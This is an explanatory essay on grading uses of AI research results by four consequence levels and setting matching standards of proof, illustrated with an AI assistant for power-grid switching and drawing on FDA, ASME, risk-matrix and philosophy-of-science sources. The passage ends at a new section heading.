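# Grading AI Research Results by Consequence: What Evidence Each Kind of Decision Requires

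## What a consequence level is and what it grades

A consequence level is a grade that an organisation gives to a particular use of a research result, based on how much harm would follow from relying on the result if it were wrong. At higher levels, the organisation requires more evidence before it acts, and it looks for checkers who are more independent of the original team. The results are either about AI, such as a safety measurement on a language model, or produced by AI, such as a proof that a model wrote.

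Suppose a laboratory tests an AI assistant on 300 simulated power grid incidents. A transformer fails or a storm takes out a line, and the assistant has to recommend which circuit breakers to open and close. It never gives an unsafe switching instruction, one that would overload equipment or put current into a line where a crew is working.

The research team uses the result to pick this assistant over two rivals for further study. If the result is misleading, the team loses a few weeks and goes back to the other two. This is Level 1, internal use, where a result guides a team's own next steps and an error wastes time but is easy to reverse.

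Level 2, organisational use, covers results used to support a public claim or to allocate money, staff or computing power. The figure reaches this level when the laboratory publishes it and funds a two-year programme based on it. Outsiders then repeat the claim, and the laboratory spends salaries and computing time on the programme. If the figure is wrong, a correction and a new budget slowly repair most of the damage.

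A grid operator reads the publication and approves the assistant to advise its control room staff, who do the switching themselves. This is Level 3, deployment use, in which the result supports releasing, approving or certifying a system that other people will depend on.

Level 4, critical use, covers decisions in which an error could cause severe or irreversible harm, as in national security or critical infrastructure. The operator's later decision to let the assistant open breakers on its own belongs at this level. A wrong command now takes effect at once, and restoring power does not undo any harm the outage did to a patient on a home ventilator.

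The simulations are the same in all four cases and only their use differs, so a result has no level apart from its use. The seriousness of the topic doesn't determine the level either. A measurement of how much a model knows about pathogens is at Level 1 as long as a team uses it only to choose its next test. If an automatic breaker relies on the clocks in log files, a finding about drift in those clocks is at Level 4.

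Grading is harder than it looks because a result can be put to new uses. The laboratory that published at Level 2 may never have considered that its result would be used in a control room. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) address the same difficulty for conference papers in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. They grade a claim by what people are reasonably likely to do with it, whatever its authors intended. That suits a publisher, who cannot track what every reader does with a result. An organisation that adopts a result for its own decision knows the use and has to grade the result again for that use.

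*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) sets a stricter rule for one kind of step, an increase in an AI system's authority. It ranks that authority in four levels: recommending, acting with approval, acting alone within a cap, and acting alone without a cap. Evidence from a lower level never carries over to a higher one. Under that rule, a spotless year as an adviser would not qualify the grid assistant to open breakers, because staff filtered its proposals throughout that year.

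### Terms

A result is any research output that someone may act on. Its influence is how much a decision depends on it compared with the other evidence available. The 300 simulations have little influence on the approval if the operator also has two winters of records from its own control room, but the approval depends entirely on them if the operator has no other evidence.

Inherent consequence is the harm an error could cause before safeguards are taken into account. The idea comes from risk management. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) applies it to AI with a method for connecting test evidence to decisions about deployed systems. On this view, a strong safeguard lowers the remaining risk but does not change the original classification.

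An adviser can be graded lower than an assistant that acts alone, even though the same wrong instruction lies behind both and safeguards, including a person who can refuse a recommendation, earn no credit. Srivastava's definition allows this because it judges inherent risk under the authority that the system is meant to have, and an adviser's inability to move a breaker is part of the use. Whether tired staff would catch a bad recommendation is a separate claim about a control, and it needs its own evidence. If they approve whatever appears on the screen, the adviser is effectively operating the breakers, and the use belongs at Level 4. The line between Level 3 and Level 4 can therefore depend on whether control room staff check the recommendations, which the simulations did not test.

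The standard of proof is how probable a claim must be, given the evidence, before one acts on it. If 300 simulated incidents produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero. The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level, usually 95%. In this case the 95% bound is just under one in a hundred, provided that the simulated incidents are independent of one another and resemble real ones.

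Independence is how separate those who produce or check the evidence are from those who gain from the conclusion. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Evidence expiry is the date or change after which evidence may no longer support a decision. A new version of the assistant would be such a change, and a new tool it can call might be one too. Most of these ideas are older than AI, and Srivastava does not claim that the method's components are new. Srivastava reports no empirical validation of the method as a whole and lists seven hypotheses for others to test.

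### Grades that look similar

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tiers for AI systems as categories of expected harm, each with mitigations that the developer fixes in advance. Expected harm includes likelihood, so in the paper's illustration a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. A consequence level leaves likelihood out because it assumes that the result is wrong. A mitigation can also move a system into a lower risk tier, but an emergency stop in the control room does not lower the consequence level of the grid decision.

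A developer's capability threshold grades what a model can do. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems with no person guiding each step. The grid assistant might fall far below every such threshold and still black out a city, since opening the wrong breaker takes no special skill. Developers can also change their own thresholds. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that includes the "Critical" threshold.

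The evaluation behind a capability finding is itself a result, and it gets a consequence level once someone uses it to decide on a release. The two grades can therefore both apply to one decision while measuring different things.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how far outsiders can trust the findings of an audit of an AI developer. A decision at consequence Level 4 may have only an AAL-1 audit behind it, and Brundage and colleagues consider the two highest AALs not yet feasible. An organisation that read a low AAL as its consequence level would wrongly conclude that little was at stake.

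Disclosure tiers grade access to the evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims by whether the evidence can go to the public (T1), only to confidential reviewers (T2), or not even to them (T3). They argue that the gravest claims come with the least open evidence. A routine benchmark paper ships with code and a fixed test set, while a report that outside testers found no worrying help with weapons typically gives prose and no protocol. Their ordering of claim types is a judgement that draws on transparency indices, not a count of claims. It is still a good reason to grade consequence and access separately, because an organisation that merged the two grades could not describe the mismatch between them.

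*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) presents another ladder, which sets how strongly a writer may word a scientific claim produced by an AI system, given the available evidence. At L0, where the ladder starts, a writer may state that an AI proposed a possible mechanism or candidate if the proposal is conceptually plausible and consistent with the literature. A consequence level instead sets the evidence that a decision requires. A modest, accurate sentence can fully satisfy the wording ladder and still have far too little evidence behind it for an operator who wants to act on it.

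### Published ladders

At least three published schemes grade by something close to consequence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes an Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA), whose eight principles include open protocols, complete reporting, independent verification and explicit accounting for uncertainty. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes a system for evaluating generative AI in companies. The third scheme is in *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO).

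| Scheme | What it grades | Its tiers, lowest first | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navaie's ECAISA | Claims from AI safety and alignment research | T0 exploratory; T1 research claims; T2 safety claims; T3 deployment-critical | Deployment and governance decisions together; no separate tier for irreversible action |
| EnterpriseVal, by Ali and colleagues | Uses of generative AI in a company | C1 internal, reversible; C2 informs judgement; C3 alters records or decisions; C4 regulatory, customer or financial harm | Harm to customers, finances or regulatory standing; no separate tier for irreversible action |
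| Operating model by CDDO | AI-enabled public services | R1 low; R2 medium; R3 high; R4 critical | Safety, legal exposure and vulnerable groups together; no separate tier for irreversible action |

ECAISA comes closest to grading research results. Its tiers determine how much of the code applies. At T0, for early conceptual work, researchers label conjectures as conjectures, keep a light register of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. T1 covers empirical claims that steer research agendas. For these, researchers provide a preregistration or an analysis plan, full reporting that includes null results, and a package that lets others replicate the work. T2 covers claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure. Navaie asks for adversarial verification or independent replication, a report from a red team (people who try to break the result), an audit of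 the uncertainties, and a choice of disclosure level for sensitive material. T3 covers claims that justify deployment or governance decisions. All eight principles apply to these claims unless researchers document that publication would itself be dangerous. T3 also requires auditable records and checks against gaming the code.

T1 and T3 depend on what someone does with a claim, but T2 depends on what the claim is about. A team that uses a finding on deceptive behaviour only to plan next week's experiment would still need a replication or a hostile test. There is a case for this, since others tend to reuse such claims, but it is grading by topic. T3 is odder, because it puts the control-room adviser and the breaker-opening assistant at the same level, even though Navaie holds that evidence should be more stringent the more severe and irreversible a possible failure is.

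Ali and colleagues keep those two apart by other means. They grade autonomy on its own scale, from A0 for a system that answers questions to A4 for one that acts within bounds and has its work reviewed afterwards. The two numbers together set the intensity of evaluation:

$$E(a,c) = \left\lceil \frac{a+c}{2} \right\rceil$$

Intensity is the average of autonomy *a* and consequence *c*, rounded up. An assistant that opens breakers by itself, rated A4 and C4, gets an intensity of 4, which requires an adversarial test suite, independent validation and monitoring in operation. An assistant that only gives advice, if counted as A1, gets 3 and no longer needs independent validation, although a wrong recommendation could still black out a city. Averaging therefore lets low autonomy reduce the intensity even when the possible harm is the same. The consequence tiers are also ambiguous for the adviser,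 because C2 describes how an output is used in the work and C4 describes a kind of harm. The adviser fits both, since it "informs judgement" and could harm customers. If it is rated C2, its intensity falls to 2.

CDDO grades whole services, so a research result counts only as evidence about a service. Internal lookups are graded R1, drafting assistants for staff R2, and benefits triage R3. For R4 services, the office asks for independent assurance, an external audit, a kill-switch and quarterly recertification. Both grid uses would be graded R4 because both have safety consequences.

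These ladders have had little testing. Navaie reports an audit of eight alignment papers against the eight principles, with a kappa of 0.79 (1 would mean perfect agreement between raters). This is evidence that people can score papers consistently, but not that the four tiers sort claims well. Ali and colleagues piloted EnterpriseVal on three workflows at a global bank, two at C3 and one at C2, so the top tier was not tested. The pilot did not record sample sizes or confidence intervals.

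The labels also differ between schemes. T1 means a routine research claim for Navaie, fully public evidence for Vishwarupe and colleagues, and the strictest tier of monitoring for Srivastava, where a lower number means more scrutiny.

No common standard prescribes a ladder for research results. Even for the risk tiers of AI systems, Caputo and colleagues found that organisations had taken different and sometimes incompatible approaches. The four-level ladder is a working synthesis, and where to draw its boundaries is a matter of judgement. It places a team's next experiment and a laboratory's budget on separate levels, although both could fall under ECAISA's T1. It also separates ordinary deployment from irreversible action. Srivastava's method gives some support to this last distinction, because it counts any irreversible consequence as high, whatever its severity.

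The main drawback of the extra level is that people will argue over which side of the line a use falls on. An organisation that dropped Level 4 to avoid these arguments and graded autonomy separately, as Ali and colleagues do, would still cover the breakers. But it would miss the case of a commander who orders a strike based on an AI system's forecast, because the system has no autonomy even though the order cannot be taken back.

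## How to assign a level to a result

To grade a result, an organisation starts from the decision that someone wants to rest on it. The person doing the grading takes seven steps in order:

1. Write down the decision and who will make it.
2. State what the result contributes to that decision.
3. Describe the harm that would follow if the result were wrong and the decision relied on it.
4. Rate that harm by severity, reach, duration and reversibility.
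5. Rate the result's influence against the other evidence available.
6. Look for graver uses of the result that one can reasonably foresee, and grade the gravest.
7. Record the level, who assigned it and why.

No standard prescribes this sequence, which combines steps from several published methods. The early steps mostly guard against vagueness. "Use the assistant" is too vague to grade, while "approve the assistant to advise staff in the northern control room from March" is specific enough to show who would be harmed by an error. For step 2, it helps to ask what the organisation would do if the result had been the opposite. If it would do the same thing, the result doesn't affect that decision and needs no level for it.

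The four ratings in step 4 come from Srivastava's R-BED method, in which organisations record possible consequences in twelve categories, from physical safety to reputation, and measure the additional harm against a stated baseline. On a power grid, storms cut off customers whatever software the control room uses, so only the extra outages and injuries from a wrong instruction count. Reach includes failures with a common cause. If twenty control rooms run the same assistant, one flaw can affect all of them in the same storm.

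The level then follows from three questions. The grader starts at the top and stops at the first yes.

- Could the decision lead to severe or irreversible harm without anyone else having to make a decision in between? If so, the use is at Level 4.
- Will other people depend on a system that the decision releases, approves or certifies? That is Level 3.
- Does the decision make a public claim, or direct money, staff or computing power? That is Level 2.
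- If every answer is no, the use is at Level 1.

An organisation has to define "severe" before it grades any results, and the definition should cover how many people a harm affects and how long it lasts. A one-hour power cut on a single street is a nuisance, but a three-day power cut across a city in winter can kill people.

### Influence and decision consequence

Step 5 comes from engineering, where teams have long had to decide how far to trust simulations of things they can't risk breaking. NASA issued its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008, five years after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Teams that follow it judge how serious the consequences of a decision are and how strongly the simulation influences that decision. They can combine the two judgements in a sample matrix to decide which simulations must meet the standard in full.

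The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) used the same pair, model influence and decision consequence, in V&V 40, its 2018 standard for simulations of medical devices. V&V stands for verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation, which checks that the equations describe the real device. An engineer who simulates stress in a heart valve first states the question and the simulation's role in answering it. The engineer then rates model influence and decision consequence, combines them into "model risk", and plans checks in proportion to that risk.

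In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied this method to AI in a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The guidance covers AI models whose output supports decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. In the first three of its seven steps, the drug's sponsor defines the question of interest, defines the model's context of use (its role and scope in answering the question) and assesses the model risk. The sponsor then plans the checks, carries them out, documents them and decides whether the model is adequate. The FDA credits V&V 40 only for the concepts in the steps up to the risk assessment. ASME wrote that standard for physics-based models, and AI models bring other problems, such as training data that don't represent the patients.

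Model influence corresponds to the influence of a result, and decision consequence is how significant an adverse outcome would be if the decision were wrong. The FDA wants sponsors to rate the two independently, and a footnote adds that the consequence rating should ignore how the model is used. The footnote also recommends considering both the probability and the severity of the adverse outcome. Since the rating already assumes the decision is wrong, this probability is best read as the chance that harm follows the mistake. A consequence level leaves likelihood out, but a grader still needs some such judgement to set far-fetched harms aside.

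The FDA's clinical example concerns a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, although some turned out to be at low risk. The sponsor now proposes to use an AI model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to let low-risk participants go home. The model's prediction alone determines who goes home, so the model's influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction without access to proper treatment, so the consequence is also high. The FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

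In the manufacturing example, an AI system inspects images of every vial of Drug B, an injectable, to check that each holds the right volume. A wrong volume can lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release. Because of this separate check, the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

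That second rating depends on which error the grader is considering. If a faulty pump underfills the whole batch, the sample will show it. But if only 10 vials in a batch of 10,000 are underfilled and the manufacturer samples 50, the chance that the sample contains even one of them is about 5%. For scattered faults, then, the manufacturer relies almost entirely on the AI system. Influence is therefore easier to rate when the grader first names the error and then asks what other evidence would reveal it.

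Sponsors can also change a model's influence. If the evidence is too weak for the model risk, one option the FDA lists is to add other kinds of evidence so that less depends on the model. In the Drug A trial, the added evidence might be a blood marker that doctors test separately. The sponsor can also test the model more rigorously, add controls, change the modelling approach, or give up the proposed use.

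A reviewer's signature does not replace separate evidence. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) describes an April warning letter in which the FDA told a drug maker that an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output from an AI agent. The article notes that nobody has settled how much review is enough. A reviewer who sees only the AI output and cannot check it does not reduce that output's influence on the decision.

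The FDA still labels the guidance "Not for implementation", and its parent department lists it as a draft. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in late July that the agency had lost its commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer, which left the pace of its AI plans uncertain. Even a final version would be a nonbinding recommendation. The two examples in the draft are hypothetical and stop at the risk assessment, so they illustrate the method without testing it. ICH M15, a related international guideline on model-informed drug development, became final in January 2026 and covers AI models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026).

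The four-level ladder works better with separate ratings for consequence and influence than with a single risk grade. A single grade of "medium" could mean a grave decision with plenty of other evidence or a modest decision that depends on one model, and these require different work. The level records the consequence, and the influence rating determines how much of the evidence required at that level has to come from this particular result.

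### Autonomy in place of influence

Ali and colleagues instead combine consequence with autonomy. Their EnterpriseVal system averages the two ratings and rounds up to get an evaluation intensity from E1 to E4. Each intensity includes the requirements of those below it and adds its own.

| Intensity | Minimum that it adds |
|---|---|
| E1 | Grading of at least 100 units for fidelity to the permitted sources |
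| E2 | A check that graders agree; confidence intervals, with decisions based on their cautious end; at least 2 runs of each task |
| E3 | A measure of success on every one of at least 4 attempts; a limit on cost per successful task; logs of each step the system takes |
| E4 | Adversarial tests; independent validation; monitoring in operation |

A unit is whatever a reviewer inspects, which can be a whole task or a single sentence. E1 can be a very small test, because a hundred sentences might come from only five documents, and a system that misreads one document may get twenty sentences wrong at once.

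The repeated attempts at E3 matter more than they might seem to. Ali and colleagues estimate the chance that a system succeeds on all of *k* attempts at a task as

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{K}{k}$$

where *n* is the number of tasks, *K* is the number of attempts at each one, and *c* is how many of those attempts succeeded. Take one task on which a system succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts. Its success rate is 75%, but with *k* = 4 the formula gives 15/70, or about 21%. Someone who runs the system four times in a row should expect at least one failure most of the time.

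Averaging autonomy and consequence can set evaluation intensity too low for systems with little autonomy. Ali and colleagues say that their matrix keeps people from under-evaluating a high-consequence assistant on the grounds that it "only drafts". This holds for a drafting assistant at A1 and C4, which gets E3. But a question-answering system at A0 and C4 gets only E2, even if engineers ask it how much current a line can safely carry. Requiring intensity to be at least as high as the consequence rating would close that gap, though many simple tools would then need more evaluation.

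The matrix is a proposal, and the bank pilot gives it little support. All three workflows needed at least E2 under the formula, but the pilot lacked the confidence intervals that E2 requires.

In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested a similar approach, a "possible two-axis framework" for medical devices that use generative AI. One axis runs from software that supplies information to software that acts by itself, and the other is the consequence of relying on a wrong output. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that risk generally rises along both axes. The framework is preliminary, and the agency was taking comments until 19 October.

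The procedure rates influence and treats autonomy as part of the description of the decision. Autonomy is a sensible second rating for a system that acts, but it works poorly for measurements and forecasts, which make up most research results. These have no autonomy, yet they can be the only basis for a decision.

### Before or after safeguards

Srivastava grades the inherent consequence, not the harm that remains after safeguards are applied. The reason given is that a high classification triggers stricter rules, and the existence of a safeguard should not lower that classification. One of those rules gives credit for a safeguard only if someone has shown that it works under realistic failure. If the mere presence of a safeguard lowered the grade, the organisation would avoid the rule that requires it to test the safeguard.

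Srivastava's breakdown of expected loss shows where that test belongs:

$$E[L_F \mid A] = P(F \mid A)\; P(H \mid F, A)\; E[S \mid H, F, A]$$

The expected loss from a system, as configured, is the probability that it fails, times the probability that a failure gets past the controls and causes harm, times the average severity of that harm. Each factor needs its own evidence. The 300 grid simulations are evidence only about the probability of failure, which is at most about one in a hundred at 95% confidence. If control room staff catch nine out of ten unsafe recommendations, harm follows in at most about one incident in a thousand. If nobody has measured how often staff catch them, the defensible upper bound is still about one in a hundred.

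That can be measured. Ali and colleagues propose planting known defects in a system's output and counting how many the reviewers find, which they call the reviewer catch rate. For example, an operator could insert 50 bad recommendations into training shifts and count how many the staff refuse.

There is a real case for grading the risk that remains after safeguards. Nearly everything in a hospital or a power station could go badly wrong without them, so inherent grading can put most uses at the top level and fail to distinguish between them. Engineers may also feel that they gain nothing by building a good safeguard. Under inherent grading, the benefit comes later, when the decision maker can approve the use because tested controls make the remaining risk acceptable. The safeguard does not excuse anyone from producing the evidence.

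Some limits are hard to classify because they could count as either a safeguard or a feature of the use. An assistant wired to a single test line cannot black out a city, and it would be strange to grade it as if it could. If the assistant is connected to other lines and a software filter blocks its commands to them, the filter may fail. It therefore makes sense to count the lack of a connection as part of the use and the filter as a safeguard. However, Srivastava lists limits on a system's permitted actions among the deployment controls, so a strict reader of the method might give no credit for either.

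### Intended use or likely use

A grader who considers only the intended use knows which use to grade for and can check whether people keep to it. This works well in drug regulation, where a sponsor has to state the context of use and the FDA can object to it. The approach is poorly suited to publication because readers can use a result however they like, so Vishwarupe and colleagues grade by likely use. Even in regulation, intended use is harder to apply to general-purpose systems. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the agency's paper on generative AI devices lists uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use among the risks particular to such devices.

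Likely use has the opposite weakness, since it is hard to say which uses to leave out. People can imagine a way for any result to contribute to a disaster, and an organisation that counted every such path would put everything at Level 4. Step 6 should therefore count a use only if the grader can name a plausible user and describe how the result would reach that user's decision. The use should also be possible without a further decision by the grader's own organisation. A team that keeps a finding to itself doesn't have to grade it as a public claim, because publishing would be a new decision with its own grade. Once the finding is published, other people can use it without the organisation's permission, so foreseeable uses count from the start.

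### Why the procedure has no score

Turning the ratings into numbers and multiplying them, as many organisations would, can go wrong. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix built from categories of likelihood and severity can give a higher rating to a smaller risk.

Suppose a committee scores the chance that a result is wrong as 1 below 10%, 2 from 10% to 50%, and 3 above 50%. It scores the harm as 1 below $1 million, 2 from $1 million to $10 million, and 3 above $10 million. It then multiplies the two scores.

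| | Chance of error | Harm | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 9% | $200 million | 1 × 3 = 3 | $18 million |
| Result B | 12% | $1.5 million | 2 × 2 = 4 | $180,000 |

Result A has a 9% chance of causing a $200 million loss, and Result B has a 12% chance of causing an $11 million loss. Result B gets the higher score and would get more checking, although its expected loss is $1.32 million and Result A's is $18 million. The error arises because 9% and 12% fall in different probability categories, while both losses fall in the top harm category.

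Cox also found that matrices do worst when the more severe harms are less likely, and that they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Something similar may happen with influence and consequence, because organisations tend to gather more evidence for graver decisions, which lowers the influence of each result. A matrix that lets low influence offset high consequence would then assign many of the gravest uses a middle level.

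One reply is to use ordered rules, in which no low rating can cancel a high one. Srivastava never multiplies ordinal ratings (ratings that give only an order, like low and high) and calls a consequence high if it is severe *or* irreversible. The ladder's three questions work the same way. If the organisation counts a $200 million loss as severe, and the loss could happen without anyone else making a decision first, Result A goes to Level 4 even though an error is unlikely.

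This removes the particular mistake in the table, but it doesn't fully answer Cox. Two uses at Level 4 can still differ a thousandfold in expected loss, and the ladder can't be used to choose which to work on first. An organisation that has usable figures for probability and loss should compare those directly. A level only sets the minimum evidence for one decision, and a coarse grade can be enough for that.

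The other reply is to write down the reasons for each rating. A later reader can argue with a sentence such as "we rated the harm reversible because the old software can be restored within an hour", but can do little with a score of 4 alone. The record should name the other evidence behind the influence rating and any foreseeable uses that the grader dismissed. It should also name a person rather than a department, so that readers know whom to ask about the reasoning. Written reasons also make deliberate under-grading easier to spot. How well either reply works in practice is unknown.

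### The four grid decisions, step by step

The simulated incidents from the power grid example give the following grades. The operator here has no other evidence about the assistant.

| Step | Pick an assistant to study | Publish the figure and fund a programme | Approve it as an adviser | Let it open breakers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision maker | Research team | Laboratory | Grid operator | Grid operator |
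| 2. What the result contributes | Puts one assistant ahead of two rivals | Supports the claim and the budget | Suggests that unsafe advice is rare | Suggests that unsafe commands are rare |
| 3. Harm if it is wrong | Wasted work | Misled readers, wasted money | Staff receive unsafe advice and may follow it | Blackout, injured line crew |
| 4. Severity | Low | Moderate | High if staff follow it | Severe |
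| 4. Reach | One team | Laboratory and its readers | Everyone the control room serves | Everyone the control room serves |
| 4. Duration | Weeks | Up to two years | Hours to days | Hours to days; some injuries are permanent |
| 4. Reversibility | Easy | Slow, mostly possible | Staff can refuse the advice first | None for deaths and some injuries |
| 5. Influence | High | High | High | High |
| 6. Gravest foreseeable use | The same | An operator relies on the figure | Staff approve whatever appears | The same |
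| Level | 1 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | 4 |

The simulations have high influence on the research team's choice because they are the only evidence the team has, but the choice is still Level 1 because it is low-stakes and reversible.

Publication is Level 2 based on its intended use. Step 6 complicates this because grid operators are an obvious audience for a figure about grid incidents, and one of them could use it to approve the assistant without asking the laboratory. The laboratory can either gather the evidence for Level 3 before publishing or keep the use at Level 2 by narrowing the claim. For instance, it could state next to the figure that the result covers only simulated incidents and does not support use in a control room. The warning won't stop every reader from relying on the figure, but it makes doing so much harder to defend. An operator is unlikely to go straight from the publication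 to automatic switching, so the laboratory can record that it considered this case and set it aside.

The adviser stays at Level 3 only if the operator has evidence that staff check its advice, such as the share of planted errors they catch. Without that evidence, the operator should grade the use at Level 4.

A grader following the FDA's method would describe this difference as one of influence. The question of interest in both control room cases is which breakers to open, and a wrong answer is equally dangerous whoever acts on it, so the decision consequence is high for both. Staff who read the instruments themselves bring other evidence to each switching decision, which lowers the assistant's influence and could reduce its model risk to medium. An assistant that switches alone is the sole basis for each command, like the model that sends trial participants home, so its model risk is high.

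For automatic switching, the answer to the Level 4 question is clearly yes, and the remaining steps mainly fill in the record. A usable entry might read: "This result is Level 4 with high influence because a wrong command could put current into a line where a crew is working, and nobody approves the command first. The 300 simulations are our only evidence. We did not count the emergency stop as a safeguard because we have not tested it during a live fault. The head of network operations assigned this level."

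## How to set the standard of proof

How sure someone has to be before acting on a claim depends on the consequence level, which shows how much harm an error could do, and on what they lose by holding back if the claim is true.

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, given the evidence so far. Let *A* be the loss from acting on the claim if it is false, and *B* the loss from not acting if it is true. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*A* from acting and *pB* from not acting, so acting is the better choice when

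$$(1-p)A < pB, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{A}{A+B}$$

Only the ratio of *A* to *B* matters, so people can count losses in weeks, dollars or injuries as long as they use the same unit for both.

| Claim and action | *A* | *B* | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research lead is real, so follow it | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| A system is safe, so release it | 99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| A system is dangerous, so restrict it | 1 | 99 | 0.01 |

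A team that follows a false lead wastes two weeks, and a team that ignores a real one loses four weeks of progress. A lead with a 40% chance of being real is therefore worth following, even though it is probably false.

The other two cases describe the same system and the same losses. The loss is 99 if the system is dangerous and is released, and 1 if it is safe and is held back. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of danger at 3%. That is more than enough to restrict the system, and the remaining 97% chance that it is safe is not enough to release it.

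Higher stakes therefore mean that more evidence is needed to conclude that a system is safe, and less is needed to justify precautions. An organisation that demanded strong evidence for every claim about a high-stakes system would set the standard for warnings too high, and would keep the system running until someone was 99% sure that it was dangerous.

A consequence level mostly reflects *A*, so a finding of danger that leads only to a short pause can be at a low level even when a finding that the same system is safe is at Level 4. But if a hospital already depends on the system, switching it off needlessly might do 30 units of harm instead of 1, which would raise the threshold for restricting it from 1% to 23%.

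Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose a more general version of the rule in *The AI Evaluability Gap*. An organisation acts when its confidence that the evidence warrants a decision exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much the decision matters and how much worse one possible error would be than another. They prescribe no numbers but want organisations to set the threshold in advance. If confidence falls short, the organisation can gather more evidence, put off the decision or add controls.

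Putting numbers on *A* and *B* is the hard part. It can help to work backwards from a threshold. An operator who asks for 99% certainty before a release is treating a wrong release as 99 times as bad as a needless delay. If the operator thinks a blackout would be 10,000 times as bad as the delay, the threshold should be 99.99%. Some harms may not fit on such a scale. Srivastava does not convert non-monetary harms into prices, and under R-BED a low expected loss never makes a prohibited harm acceptable.

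Sometimes nobody can defend a figure for *p* either. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) discusses an alternative, Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss. In the release example, the rule would hold the system back unless evidence ruled out danger completely, because the worst loss is 1 if the system is held back and 99 if it is released. Jeffrey considers the rule too cautious as a general policy but accepts that it suits some decisions, and he notes that nobody has worked out which ones.

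### Who should make the value judgement

Choosing *A* and *B* means judging how bad each mistake would be, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether scientists should do that. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that they cannot avoid it. No evidence fully verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a toxic ingredient in a drug is below the lethal dose than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

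Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid accepting hypotheses by reporting probabilities and letting someone else decide, because a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*.

Jeffrey nevertheless defended the reply. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate a child needs to be surer of this than a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the claim cannot serve both. Applying the doctor's standard to everyone doesn't help, because it is too strict for the vet. If the scientist reports a probability, each of them can apply their own threshold.

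Jeffrey also denied that scientists have to accept hypotheses about probabilities. But he considered Rudner's point one of the most serious objections to his own view, and admitted that the view's difficulties might be fatal. One difficulty is that scientists rarely assign probabilities to hypotheses. Physics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws and attach no probabilities to them.

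In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas gave a different answer to Jeffrey, arguing that scientists make choices long before they report a probability and that errors in those choices also have consequences. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists re-examined the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three readings gave different tumour counts. In 1990, the seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities and decided by majority vote.

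A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will raise fewer false alarms but miss more cancers. Regulators then see a lower risk and may relax the rules, as the state of Maine did after the 1990 reading. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, but the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could tell which slides came from those doses. A regulator who receives only the final risk estimate cannot undo these judgements.

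The same thing can happen with the 300 grid simulations. Suppose the assistant put a line slightly over its rated current for a minute in three of them, and the laboratory decided this was not unsafe. The laboratory would then report no failures and a 95% upper bound of just under 1% on the failure rate. If it had counted the three cases as failures, the bound would be about 2.6%. An operator who receives only the lower figure unknowingly accepts the laboratory's view of brief overloads.

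Jeffrey's division of labour still makes sense for most organisations, because the same result serves several decisions and the laboratory doesn't know what each user stands to lose. But the laboratory should report its borderline cases and show how the figure changes when it counts them differently. This is harder for an adviser when a minister wants a plain recommendation. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for such advisers, on practical grounds.

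### From a tolerable failure rate to a test size

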